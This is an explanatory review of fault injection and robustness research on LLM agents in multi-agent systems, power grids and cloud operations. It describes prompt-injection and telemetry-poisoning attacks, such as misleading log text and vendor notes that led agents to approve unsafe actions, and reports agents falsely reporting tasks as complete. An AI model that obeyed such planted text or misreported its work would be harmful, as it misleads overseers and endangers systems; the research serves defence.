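Task success can hide all of these duplicates. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) had a small Google model record invoices using tools that often timed out or returned outdated data. The model succeeded in 96 per cent of runs, but 76 per cent of runs contained a duplicate write. Software that checked the result before retrying reduced the share of runs with duplicates to 20 per cent, while the success rate rose only four points, to 100 per cent. The comparison favours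 the software because the original agent was told to retry without checking. The sample was also small, with 25 runs per condition.

A test therefore needs its own record of the true external state, including changes that the agent later reversed. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer still paid twice for a time. The agent's report can't replace this record, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the 1,279 runs with duplicates in the main experiment.

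A second language model is also a poor substitute. Advani tested how well five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could detect false success in transcripts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best scored 0.64, apparently because the models relied on confident closing messages. Newer models may do better. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on new tasks, but when it flagged a tenth of the runs, half of its alerts were false.

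Testers also need to know what the agent could have known, and when. He et al. tried to recover this automatically from transcripts. One diagnostic tool identified about 90 per cent of the cases in which an agent adopted a false success message when counterevidence appeared early or late, but only 9 per cent when there was none, probably because nothing in those transcripts contradicted the message. The tool found the exact step of the first mistake in only 51 per cent of cases.

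In the airline example, a usable record would contain the reservation before and after the requested change, the result and time of every lookup, and the time the agent confirmed the change to the customer. Testers could then tell whether the agent never checked, checked too late or ignored what it found.

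## Lost messages and model service faults in multi-agent systems

An agent that accepts a false confirmation can pass it on to other agents. In a multi-agent system, several language model agents divide a task and exchange messages, mostly in ordinary language. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which a planner decides what to do, a worker does it with software tools, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and a fourth agent makes the final decision.

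One task was to identify two book titles. If the planner's request is lost, no agent looks for the titles. If the worker's answer is lost, the deciding agent may never see the titles the worker found. An altered answer can be a silent fault, so the verifier may approve it and the deciding agent may rely on it. If a message is misrouted, the intended agent waits while the wrong one starts on another agent's work.

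### Losing or damaging one message

Zhou and colleagues used 100 tasks, including web shopping, website administration and software repair, and three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two from the Qwen family. They arranged the agents in three ways and injected one fault per run. The fault reached its target in 15,882 of 16,200 runs, with these results:

| Arrangement | Route of the worker's evidence | Success with a fault |
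|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Through the verifier to the deciding agent | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | To a supervisor, which also decides | 3.2% |
| Flat | Through the verifier, plus a direct copy to the deciding agent | 53.0% |

The flat team did better because most of the faults affected the evidence on its way to the verifier and left the direct copy intact. When a message was lost before the worker had produced any evidence, the three arrangements differed by less than one percentage point. In a smaller experiment that corrupted every route, the flat team failed in all 18 runs.

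A team can also recover by looking for the information again. In the website administration tasks, the sequential and hierarchical teams with DeepSeek lost a tool's result while the worker was still browsing in 110 runs. The worker later received another table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the worker's final evidence was lost instead, the teams never looked for more, and no run succeeded.

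The type of task affects which fault does the most damage. Corrupted evidence caused the flat team to fail in 99.6 per cent of shopping runs but only 3.1 per cent of software repair runs. Incomplete evidence caused it to fail in 53 per cent of shopping runs and all software repair runs. A severity ranking of faults from one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

About a fifth of the failures with complete records were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2 per cent when part of a message was missing and zero when the worker's final message never arrived. These figures overstate the number of wrong answers because the test also required supporting evidence. In one silent failure, the final answer was correct but three evidence fields had disappeared.

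In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of protection on 106 failed runs. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates rescued 72 of them. Checking the evidence and fetching it again when it was missing or inconsistent rescued the other 34. The system has to fetch the evidence from its source each time, because a second copy of corrupted evidence contains the same error.

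### Fifteen faults in three systems

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, cover a wider range of faults. Their tool injects 15 types in three ways:

| Method | Fault types |
|---|---|
| Change a prompt | Conflicting roles, an order to trust another agent blindly, contradictory instructions, vague instructions |
| Rewrite an agent's response | Unworkable plan, missing key information, invented facts, wrong tool, wrong value in a tool call, malformed tool call, lost memory, context cut too short |
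| Reroute a message | Return it to the sender, send it many times, send it to unrelated agents |

The eight faults introduced by rewriting responses arise within a single agent, and the other seven affect how agents work together. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, writes the errors that have to make sense in context. None of the rerouting faults simply removes a message, but Zhou and colleagues test that case in their experiments.

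The team tested three systems, each with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes software in a fixed sequence of roles, such as planner and programmer. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent returns faulty answers for correction. Camel pairs two agents, one acting as the user and one as an assistant, to shop on a simulated website. The score is equivalent to retained performance, with these ranges over the two models:

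| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Unworkable plan | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| Blind trust | 0% | 6–71% |

Table-Critic recovered from bad plans because its judge could reject the result and start another attempt. MetaGPT had no such loop, so one bad plan could stop the whole sequence. When information was missing, MetaGPT retained over 90 per cent of its performance, compared with about 67 per cent for Camel, because all MetaGPT's agents can read a shared pool of earlier messages. MetaGPT also retained over 93 per cent under the rerouting faults. It uses ordinary program code to filter out repeated and irrelevant messages before its agents read them. Jia and colleagues could not inject rerouting faults into the other two systems because they have no comparable message-passing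 module.

The comparison between systems is weaker than it looks in the table because each system did a different task. Jia and colleagues conclude that designs with a correction loop neutralise over 40 per cent of the faults that ruin linear designs. The clearest support for this is the gap of about 45 points for unworkable plans, but that gap is between a system that answers questions about tables and one that writes code. A correction loop may be easier to build for one of these tasks than for the other.

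The low scores for vague instructions also need careful interpretation. In one example, the injector replaces "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately". No agent could reliably recover the original request from this, so a wrong result is weak evidence of how robust the agent is. Asking the user would be a sensible response, but some of the systems had no way to do so.

### Faults in calls to the model

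Agents usually reach their language model through a provider's service, which can fail in the same ways as any other tool. Losing the model is worse than losing another tool because the agent can't decide anything without it. AgentChaos, a fault injector from 2026, intercepts the web traffic between an agent and its model and alters the replies, so developers don't have to change the agent's code.

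It uses six basic faults: a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut to 30 per cent of its length, garbled characters and a reply in the wrong format. Each can affect the model's text or its tool calls, and can occur once, on every call, on 30 per cent of calls at random, or on the first three calls. This gives 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 settings. Another eight represent more complex scenarios, and nine place a fault at a particular position, making 65 in all.

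The project's website gives the average loss in success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The losses are in percentage points:

| Design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (fixed sequence) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen (conversation) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (repeated revision) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

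The table doesn't support the website's claims that the ranking of designs is identical for all four models and that architecture rather than model capability determines robustness. MapCoder is always worst, but the order of the other three changes. EvoMAC loses the least with Claude and the second most with every other model. Averaged over the four models, these three designs lose nearly the same amount, between 19.1 and 20.6 points, whereas changing the model used in any one of them changes its loss by 5 to 6.5 points.

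The number of calls could explain part of MapCoder's poor result. If 30 per cent of calls have a fault, a design that makes three calls avoids all faults 34 per cent of the time (0.7³), but one that makes ten calls avoids them only 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰). A fair comparison would also report how many faults each design received. The website gives neither this number nor the starting success rates, so readers can't calculate retained performance. It also gives no margins of error, which matters when the differences are this small.

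Losses were larger when the fault recurred on every call, reaching 62.4 points. Retrying doesn't help because the next reply has the same fault. According to the website, the differences between designs also disappeared, which is unsurprising because no arrangement of agents can finish the task if the model service they depend on is down for the whole run.

The more complex scenarios lowered MapCoder's score by up to 86.4 points. One delays the reply and then returns an error, and another removes the tool calls and adds a content-filter message. But not all eight scenarios are combinations, since they include a delay with no other change. Unlike the LIBERO-Plus experiments on robot arms, the website doesn't compare each combination with its separate parts.

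### Does the design matter more than the model?

Other experiments partly support AgentChaos. In tests on 1,408 matched faults, Zhou and colleagues found that switching to the flat arrangement turned 19.3 to 27.0 per cent of failures into successes, while switching to another model did so for 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also compared structures, using teams with clumsy or malicious members. Jia and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that the spread of errors depends critically on a team's structure.

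The main counterexample is the blind-trust fault in MAS-FIRE. The injector told Table-Critic's judge to accept everything the answering agent produced, then put errors into the answers. With GPT-5, the system still solved only 22 of the 348 tasks it had solved before (6%). With the weaker DeepSeek-V3, it still solved 221 of 313 (71%), because DeepSeek often ignored the corrupted instruction and checked the answer, while GPT-5 followed it. With GPT-5, all three designs nearly or completely collapsed under this fault.

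A stronger model can also help. When the injector added invented facts, MetaGPT retained 45.3 per cent of its performance with GPT-5 and 23.3 per cent with DeepSeek-V3. Jia and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 comparing the false information with the original task, which was still readable in the shared pool.

These results suggest that the answer depends on the fault. If a message goes missing, the team needs another copy or another chance to look, and a better model can't supply either. If a message is false but plausible, or an instruction is corrupt, an agent has to question it, and models differ greatly in whether they do. Zhou and colleagues mostly tested faults in a single handoff, and only one of the three teams had access to an intact copy, so design was almost certain to have a large effect.

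### What goes wrong in service

Incident records show which faults occur in practice. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 incidents in systems that combine language models with document search, tools and other components. They took 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports:

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Share | Most common cause |
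|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | 38 | 25.3% | Outdated or mismatched search index |
| Text generation | 31 | 20.7% | Invented answers based on poor search results |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% | Delays spreading from a slow tool |
| Coordination | 28 | 18.7% | Endless retries or loops |
| Links between components | 24 | 16.0% | Mismatched data types |

A mismatched index was the most common single cause, at 10.7 per cent of incidents. These search systems convert documents and questions into lists of numbers and look for documents whose numbers resemble the question's. At one company, a scheduled job began converting the documents with a new model while questions were still converted with the old one. The search kept returning results, but they were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained.

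In 51 per cent of incidents, the system passed its health checks while producing wrong output. Operators took 4.2 days on average to detect these silent failures and 12 minutes to detect a crash. By contrast, 90 per cent of the faults injected in Rabanser and colleagues' protocol were visible errors. AgentChaos has more faults that can go unnoticed, such as shortened replies. None of its 65 settings reproduces a mismatched search index, although its website describes them as covering all real-world failure modes.

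Faults in deployed systems also affect many tasks at once. In 8 of the 10 incidents where delays spread from a tool, one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60 to 80 per cent within minutes, because waiting tasks used up memory and blocked others. An experiment that runs one task at a time would record only one slow task. Retries can add to the problem, as when an agent system spent $2,400 over a weekend repeating a request that could not succeed.

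Paul and Nandy report shares of incidents, not rates, so their figures can't show how often a fault occurs per thousand tasks. They also left out incidents without a documented cause, and cloud outages unless the system's own design had made them worse. For model service failures, they cite a 2025 analysis by Ranganathan and colleagues of 156 serious incidents. About 60 per cent began in the software that runs the models, and timeouts made up roughly 40 per cent of those, or about a quarter of all incidents. This supports including timeouts in tests, but not focusing on them almost exclusively.

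Paul and Nandy also tested protections by injecting faults into a six-component system. A circuit breaker stops calls to a component after five failures in 30 seconds and returns a prepared fallback. It reduced the average spread of failures from 3.8 components to 0.4. Quality checks between components caught 73 per cent of silent failures. With three or more protections, average recovery time fell from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes. Silent failures in service took days just to detect, so neither recovery time is realistic for them. The unprotected system also lacked ordinary retries, so the benefit over a typical system is probably smaller.

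### Finding the fault afterwards

When a team of agents fails, developers usually start with the trace, a record of every model call, tool call and message with its timing and content. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*When Agentic Executions Fail*, 2026) tested how well language models can find a fault from this record. They ran five multi-agent applications on five inputs each, once with each of ten kinds of fault and once without any, which gave 275 traces. They then removed every sign of the injection and asked five models to rank the likely faults. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, is a separate project from AgentChaos.

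DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model, named the right fault first in 24.8 per cent of the faulty traces. The four smaller Qwen models managed 13.6 to 19.2 per cent, where random guessing would give about 9 per cent. DeepSeek identified the right component in 31 per cent of cases, and both the fault and the component in 22 per cent. The results varied widely by fault. The table counts how often the right answer was among a model's top three, out of 25 traces:

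| Fault | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returned an error | 25 | 24 |
| Message to another agent timed out | 20 | 23 |
| Tool replied 15 seconds late | 9 | 11 |
| Task went to the wrong agent | 3 | 10 |
| Agent repeated the same tool call | 6 | 2 |
| Tool reply had altered content | 5 | 4 |
| Safety check wrongly approved a request | 1 | 1 |

A short program should be able to find some of these faults easily, such as a late tool or a repeated call, because the traces listed the duration of each step and the number of identical calls. Zhang and colleagues left such a program for future work. Since the traces contain the evidence for these faults, the models' low scores show that they read traces badly. Trace length is one obstacle. The median full trace was about 108,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), so most of the tests used a summary with one line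 per step.

A fault-free run of the same input made faults with a measurable baseline easier to identify. It raised Qwen3-14B's top-three success by 55 percentage points when an oversized reply had filled the model's context, and by 35 points when tools responded late. But it made altered tool replies slightly harder to identify, and operators investigating a real failure rarely have such a run for comparison.

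The result for safety checks is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues define the fault as approving a request that breaks the rules, but later say detection was poor because the input was harmless and the normal check approved it too. If so, the forged approval matched the correct one, and no method could have found the fault from the approval alone. A useful test would need requests that the check should reject, with the rules included in the record.

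In experiments, developers can record the injected fault in the trace. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks an injected delay on the entry for the message it affected, such as the handoff from a planner to a programmer. Testers can then follow the consequences from that entry, but they have to remove the mark, which would reveal the answer, before asking another program to find the fault.

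Diagnosis was also unreliable in AgentChaos, where fixed rules identified about 52 per cent of faults and language models about 47 per cent. These methods identified truncated replies, the most damaging of the basic faults, only 4.3 per cent of the time, and developers tended to blame the model's ability instead. A reply that stops at the length limit normally comes with a label giving that reason. Software could check for this label before passing the reply to the next agent, although a broken connection may cut a reply short without leaving a label.

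## Corrupted measurements in power grids, networks and computing centres

Agents that run a power grid, a phone network or a computing centre depend on telemetry, such as voltage readings and server logs. A typical agent reads the telemetry and passes it to another program. In a power grid, that program is usually a solver, which calculates how voltages and power flows will respond to a change, and in a computing centre it may be a diagnostic tool. The agent then proposes an action, such as opening a switch or restarting a service.

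Al-Refai and colleagues consider it safer to have a solver do the calculations than to leave them to the language model. Using a solver helps stop the model from making up numbers, but a solver that receives a false measurement will calculate a precise answer for a grid state that differs from the real one.

### How a false measurement reaches the grid

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated this problem on a local grid with 26 solar power systems. Solar output pushes up the voltage, so the operator caps how much power the systems may export, and an agent can ask to raise the cap. The voltage has to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. With invented numbers, a false measurement takes this route:

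1. The true voltage near a solar system is 1.040. An attacker who controls the solar systems' data sends false readings.
2. A program called a state estimator combines these readings with other measurements, load forecasts and records of the network. It puts the voltage at 1.030.
3. The solver predicts that raising the cap will add 0.016, giving 1.046.
4. The agent proposes the change. A safety filter checks it against the same estimate and approves it, because 1.046 is below the limit.
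5. The true voltage rises to 1.056.

The same problem would affect a decision to open or close a switch, since the solver would predict the new power flows from the same false estimate. The agent and the filter agree only because they rely on the same data, just as the delivery robot and the monitor relied on one muddy camera.

The error can first be caught at the second step, when operators compare each reading with the value that the estimate implies. A large difference suggests bad data. This works if other readings contradict the false one, but local grids have few sensors. In Xia's grid, if a solar system's reported output changes by 100 kilowatts, the estimate typically changes by 99, leaving a difference of only 1 kilowatt.

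A second check uses smart meters, whose readings reach the operator by a separate channel. The filter adds the predicted rise to the meter reading rather than to the estimate. In the example, that gives 1.040 + 0.016 = 1.056, so the filter rejects the request. A third check is to make a quarter or half of the change and compare the actual rise with the prediction.

Xia tested these checks on 1,654 requests. The table gives percentages:

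| Safety check | Unsafe requests approved, false solar data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase record | Safe requests rejected, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver only | 100 | 43 | 2 |
| Solver and bad-data test | 95 | 42 | 3 |
| The same, with the voltage limit lowered by 1% | 22 | 0 | 100 |
| The same, with a second reading from the solar systems | 94 | 41 | 3 |
| The same, comparing four smart meters with the estimate | 58 | 40 | 4 |
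| The same, adding the predicted rise to four meter readings | 3 | 28 | 21 |
| The same, with a partial trial of the change | 3 | 12 | 22 |

All the safe requests would have ended within 1 per cent of the limit, so the filter would probably reject fewer of them in ordinary operation.

The meter check works because its possible error has a limit. If a meter reads too low by e and the solver underestimates the rise by η, the true voltage after an approved change is at most

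1.05 + e + η

With a meter error of 0.003 and a prediction error of 0.0008, both typical of the simulation, the limit is 1.0538. It holds only at the metered points, and only if the attacker can't influence the predicted rise.

Xia then found an attack that did influence the solver's prediction. The solver started from each solar system's reported output and added the requested increase, up to the system's maximum capacity. A system that falsely reported being almost at its maximum appeared unable to add much output, so the solver predicted too small a rise. The most complete filter then approved 87 per cent of unsafe requests. Xia blocked this attack by starting from the operator's cap instead, but attacks adapted to the improved filter still got 20 per cent through. That figure is a better guide to what a well-informed attacker could achieve than the 3 per cent in the table, which comes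 from attacks designed against a simpler filter.

How the filter uses the meter readings also matters. Xia also fed the same four readings into the state estimator and set both methods to reject about the same share of safe requests. The estimator approach approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 8 per cent for the direct check. The estimator blended the true readings with the false ones, which corrected only about a sixth of the error.

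Wrong records can mislead the filter without any attacker. The third column of the table covers solar systems recorded on the wrong one of the grid's three phases. Smart meters help less here because they inherit the same wrong labels. When the records showed the wrong switch positions, the bad-data test blocked every request, safe or unsafe, and would keep doing so until someone corrected the records. Without the test, the solver check approved 44 per cent of the unsafe requests.

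### Agents with access to independent readings

Xia expected language model agents to accept the false estimate, as the simple filter had. In the experiment, three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) had a state estimator, a solver and the smart meters as tools. With false solar data and no filter, the agents caused no violations across 174 unsafe requests. They read the meters in at least 89 per cent of all episodes, noticed the higher voltages, and reduced, rejected or escalated the request.

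This is encouraging, but the agents had only a handful of tools, including the meters, and every tool result had a source label. An agent without such a list of tools might not look for a second source. The agents were also very cautious. When the data were correct and the request safe, they released only 68 to 76 per cent of the requested power, while a simple script behind Xia's filter released 96 per cent.

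Misleading inputs sometimes undermined their checks too. When a note from the company managing the solar systems said no verification was necessary, Haiku approved 2 of 29 unsafe requests in full and Sonnet approved 1. Xia's filter blocked all three. Wrong phase records caused violations in 4 of 23 unsafe requests with Haiku, 1 with Sonnet and none with Opus.

In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the filter as a tool. Haiku did so in 93 per cent of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making the check compulsory didn't reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining violations came from actions the filter had wrongly approved. At that point, improving the filter would help more than getting the agents to comply more reliably. All these results come from one simulated grid and a single-author preprint.

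### Learned controllers and lost power lines

Researchers tested learned grid controllers long before they tried language models. The best-known tests are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, in which many entrants use reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards over many simulated runs. In the first contest, described in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), programs ran a simulated grid with 20 power lines for several days in five-minute steps. By 2020 the organisers were using a grid with 59 lines, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

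One of the two tracks in the 2020 contest added an opponent, which *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes as a program that disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The 2021 opponent attacked about once a day on average and was again most likely to target heavily loaded lines. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) explains that a more aggressive opponent could have made the contest unrealistic and discouraged people from entering.

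Practice against an opponent may also help in ordinary operation. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) compared leading programs from two contests, only one of which had an opponent. The programs from the contest with an opponent also beat a top program from the other contest under the no-opponent rules. They may have been better for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent.

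*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) trained the opponent as well. The opponent could attack every 50 steps, or about every four hours at five minutes a step, but could target only about a sixth of the lines. The researchers also excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. This is reasonable for comparing controllers, since none could have saved the grid, but it limits the test to attacks that a controller has some chance of surviving.

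These opponents damage the grid but do not alter its measurements. A controller that handles a lost line well may still overload neighbouring lines if the data show the lost line in service, or if the reading never arrives. High scores in these contests are therefore no evidence of how a controller handles false or missing measurements.

### When the solver fails

Language model agents for power grids also depend on the solver. It may crash, or it may fail to converge, meaning that its repeated calculations never settle on a solution.

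*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) connected six language models to the same solver and tested them on standard model grids. All six always found a valid operating plan for a grid with 118 nodes. Five models also gave the same list of the five lines whose loss would cause the most trouble, with a maximum overload of 137 per cent, but GPT-5 Mini gave a different list and a maximum of 165 per cent. A reliable solver therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it consistently.

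If a calculation fails, GridMind is supposed to loosen the solver's tolerances, try another algorithm or ask the user. Jin and colleagues report no test of this procedure. They also announce tests with altered inputs but give no results.

One of their sample logs shows why such tests would be useful. The solver reported success, but the grid's generators produced 3,868 megawatts while its customers used 4,242. Supply has to cover demand plus losses, so about 374 megawatts were missing. The agent pointed out the gap and suggested it might be a reporting error, but still rated the solution's convergence as good. A simple check that supply matches demand could have held the answer back until someone explained the difference.

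*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can repair power grids with overloaded lines, voltages outside their limits or disconnected sections. The agent tries each plan on a copy of the grid model and undoes any plan that doesn't improve the grid. Four of six models solved every scenario, and the two smallest solved 63 and 44 per cent. The software checks whether a proposed action would stop the solver from converging, but none of the scenarios includes a solver outage or false data. Trying a plan on a copy can't reveal a false measurement, because the copy would contain the same error.

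*PowerChain* (Badmus, Sang and colleagues, 2025) automates the analysis of local grids. *PowerChain to PowerDAG* (Badmus) describes its successor, PowerDAG, which detects invalid tool calls before they run. This protects the solver from the agent's mistakes, but an outage can still make a valid call fail. Al-Refai and colleagues list PowerChain and GridMind among the systems whose tests don't fully cover corrupted telemetry, outdated network maps or tool outages.

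A second solver helps only if it can do the same job as the first. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a different system from GridMind, lets an agent use several solvers through one interface. One models steady conditions, another models how the grid responds to a disturbance, and a third models very fast electrical effects, so they can't simply replace one another.

Some tests include calculations that won't converge, but as a problem for the agent to solve. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes 39 grid failures of this and other kinds. A language model given a single attempt at each fully repaired only 3. Such tests don't measure how an agent copes when its own solver is down.

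Most published evidence on grid agents therefore comes from curated tasks with correct data and working tools, and developers still use such tasks to compare new systems. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026), for example, reports that its system was the most accurate and the fastest on 519 of these tasks. A solver test could reuse them but have the solver return a timeout, a failure to converge or an old result computed before the most recent switch change. The old result would be a silent fault and probably the most dangerous of the three.

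### Broken services and misleading logs

Computing services have a similar gap between two kinds of test. AIOpsLab, a test environment for agents that run online services, sets up a service made of many small programs, injects faults and gives the agent the resulting telemetry. It then evaluates how the agent handles the incident from start to finish, as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes. The agent's task is to find and fix the injected fault. If the payment program runs out of memory, for instance, the logs should help the agent do this.

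A fault in the agent's information is different from a fault in the system it manages. If a log entry wrongly records a failure in a healthy payment program, an agent that trusts the entry will restart a working service. An agent could do very well on tests that only introduce faults into the system, because its logs are always accurate in those tests.

Outsiders can often influence logs without breaking into a system. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that cloud logs accurately record text that customers and attackers supply, such as file names and request details. This text could mislead a language model that reads the log, much as written signs misled robots. *LogJack* (2026) adds that applications often copy user input into their error messages, and provides 42 test cases for agents that debug cloud systems.

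*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that researchers used specially written requests to plant misleading telemetry, which led operations agents to compromise the computer clusters they were managing. A defence that cleaned the telemetry according to its structure blocked these attacks without reducing normal performance. An attacker who knew the defence might still get around it, as Xia's adapted attacks did.

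*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested attacks placed in log text on GPT-4o mini in 48 conditions. Telling the model outright to ignore its instructions didn't work when it was classifying events. Text that gave it a false role or a misleading context worked better, and summarising logs was the most vulnerable task. Each of the four defences tested failed to stop some attacks. GPT-4o mini is old, so the results may not apply to current systems.

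Clean text can still contain false numbers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that picks software libraries by their reported success rates. An attacker reports false failures for a safe library and false successes for a malicious one. Operators could compare the events that users' machines sent with those that arrived, or check whether one source supplied most of the bad reports. Like the smart meter, the first check compares the agent's data with a record from another source.

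Such checks fail if the attacker controls every source. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this limitation for an automated network defender. Its guarantees assume that the attacker can distort telemetry only within set limits and that at least one source remains trustworthy. An operator would have to confirm both assumptions before relying on the guarantees.

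Much of the research that Al-Refai and colleagues review on agents that configure communication networks concerns the operator's request rather than the telemetry. These agents turn a request in ordinary language into network settings, so an ambiguous or hostile request can become a harmful change. But even an agent that interprets the request correctly could reroute traffic onto an overloaded link if the load readings are false.

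### Silent data corruption

Computers can also produce false data without an attacker. In silent data corruption, a hardware fault changes a result and the machine reports no error. This happens more often in large systems because they have more parts. If each processor corrupted a result once in 30 years, a centre with 10,000 processors would have almost one corrupted result a day.

Computing centres protect long calculations with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the work. After a crash, the calculation restarts from the last copy. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that neither checkpoints nor agents that restart failed machines can detect silent corruption. The machine keeps running, so nothing triggers a restart, and the next checkpoint may save the wrong value.

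A better defence is to build a check into the calculation, which engineers call algorithm-based fault tolerance. Suppose a program multiplies the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the numbers 5 and 6. The results are 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39. The program also adds the two rows to get (4, 6) and multiplies that by the same numbers, which gives 56. Since 17 + 39 = 56, the results are consistent. If a faulty processor had returned 38 instead of 39, the sum would have been 55 and exposed the error. This method suits calculations with a known mathematical structure, but a language model's decision to move a job to another machine has no such sum to check.

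Silent corruption could change the calculations of an agent's own model, or the results and telemetry that the agent reads while every machine appears healthy. Al-Refai and colleagues' comparison of computing research covers checkpoints, checksums, rollback and agents that monitor for failures, but describes none of this work as a test of how an agent responds to a silently corrupted result. A hardware fault injector such as CHAOS could supply the faults for such a test.

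### Where the guarantees end

Car engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work. Al-Refai and colleagues reviewed fields including robots, vehicles, power grids, networks and computing centres, and conclude that none has yet been as systematic in measuring when an agent's guarantees stop holding.

Xia's experiment gives a small example of such a measurement. With false solar data, the most complete filter approved 19 per cent of unsafe requests when it read one smart meter, 3 per cent with four and 0.2 per cent with sixteen. But the share of safe requests it rejected rose from 11 per cent with one meter to 37 per cent with sixteen, because each extra meter added another chance for a reading error to cross the limit. Reducing the meters' fixed error from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent improved both results. For the version without the partial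 trial, the share of unsafe requests approved fell from 4.0 to 1.4 per cent, and the share of safe requests rejected fell from 36 to 9 per cent.

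## How a shared test harness would work

Tests of cars, robot arms, grid agents and booking agents all need a way to cause a fault, a record of whether it reached the agent, and a fault-free run for comparison. Most research groups have written their own software for this. Al-Refai and colleagues propose building one shared harness instead.

A July 2026 survey calls for one cross-domain adversarial test suite instead of four separate ones for power grids, robots and vehicles, computing centres, and communication networks. It proposes a "common outer harness" for fault injection, adversarial perturbation and telemetry corruption, with "pluggable domain-specific modules". Researchers could then put every system under the same kinds of stress and compare how much risk remains after each field's safety filter has acted.

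The proposal is a research direction in a survey, not a built system, and it takes up only a few sentences. It doesn't specify a fault format, a severity scale or an interface for the modules. The survey does list the faults that each field should test, and the point at which an agent's interpretation starts to have consequences:

| Field | Faults to test | Where interpretation has consequences |
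|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Rare grid events, solver failures | Between the solver and the grid |
| Robots, vehicles and drones | Degraded sensors and motors, jitter, packet loss, adversarial images | Between the planner and the motors |
| Computing centres | Data corruption, lost messages, processor failures | Between detecting a fault and recovering from it |
| Communication networks | Malicious requests, altered meaning, prompt injection | Between the operator's request and the network settings |

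A domain module would have to measure at the points in the last column, because they are the only places where it can record what the agent proposed, what the safety filter allowed and what happened next.

### One possible design

The following design illustrates one way to fill in the details. It goes beyond the survey, and nobody has built it, although existing tools already contain many of its parts.

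| Part | Belongs to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fault record | Common harness | Describes every fault in one format |
| Scheduler | Common harness | Starts and stops faults, singly or together |
| Seeds | Common harness | Fix the random events so that testers can repeat a run |
| Matched runs | Common harness | Repeat each task with and without the fault |
| Log | Common harness | Records what the agent received, proposed and did |
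| Simulator | Domain module | Calculates how the robot, grid or booking system responds |
| Fault settings | Domain module | List the possible faults and their realistic range |
| Safety filter | Domain module | Checks proposed actions as it would in real use |
| Definition of harm | Domain module | Identifies harm from the simulator's true state |

The fault record could start from the delivery robot's seven entries, such as target, duration and severity. The later cases show that it also needs:

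- the physical unit of severity, because a higher level sometimes did less damage to robot arms
- whether the fault announces itself, because language model agents cope much better with an error message than with a plausible wrong value
- every component that receives the false value, because a false arm position did little harm until the motor controller received it too
- whether the fault is an accident or an attack, and what the attacker knows

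Zhang and colleagues show that one injector can serve several systems. They placed interceptors at the same points in all five of their multi-agent applications, between each agent and its tools, its model, its safety checks and the other agents. Each fault setting specifies the interception point, the condition that triggers the fault (such as a particular tool call) and the change to make. When the fault fires, the injector logs it in a separate record of the correct answers. They also make sure that the fault is real, so a misrouted call, for example, has to reach a tool that behaves differently from the intended one.

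*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check for simulated robot arms. Eight kinds of fault, six tasks and two control models make 96 combinations. The team counted 74 of these as admissible and obtained valid evidence from 63. Without the check, some of the other 11 admissible combinations might have looked like signs of robustness.

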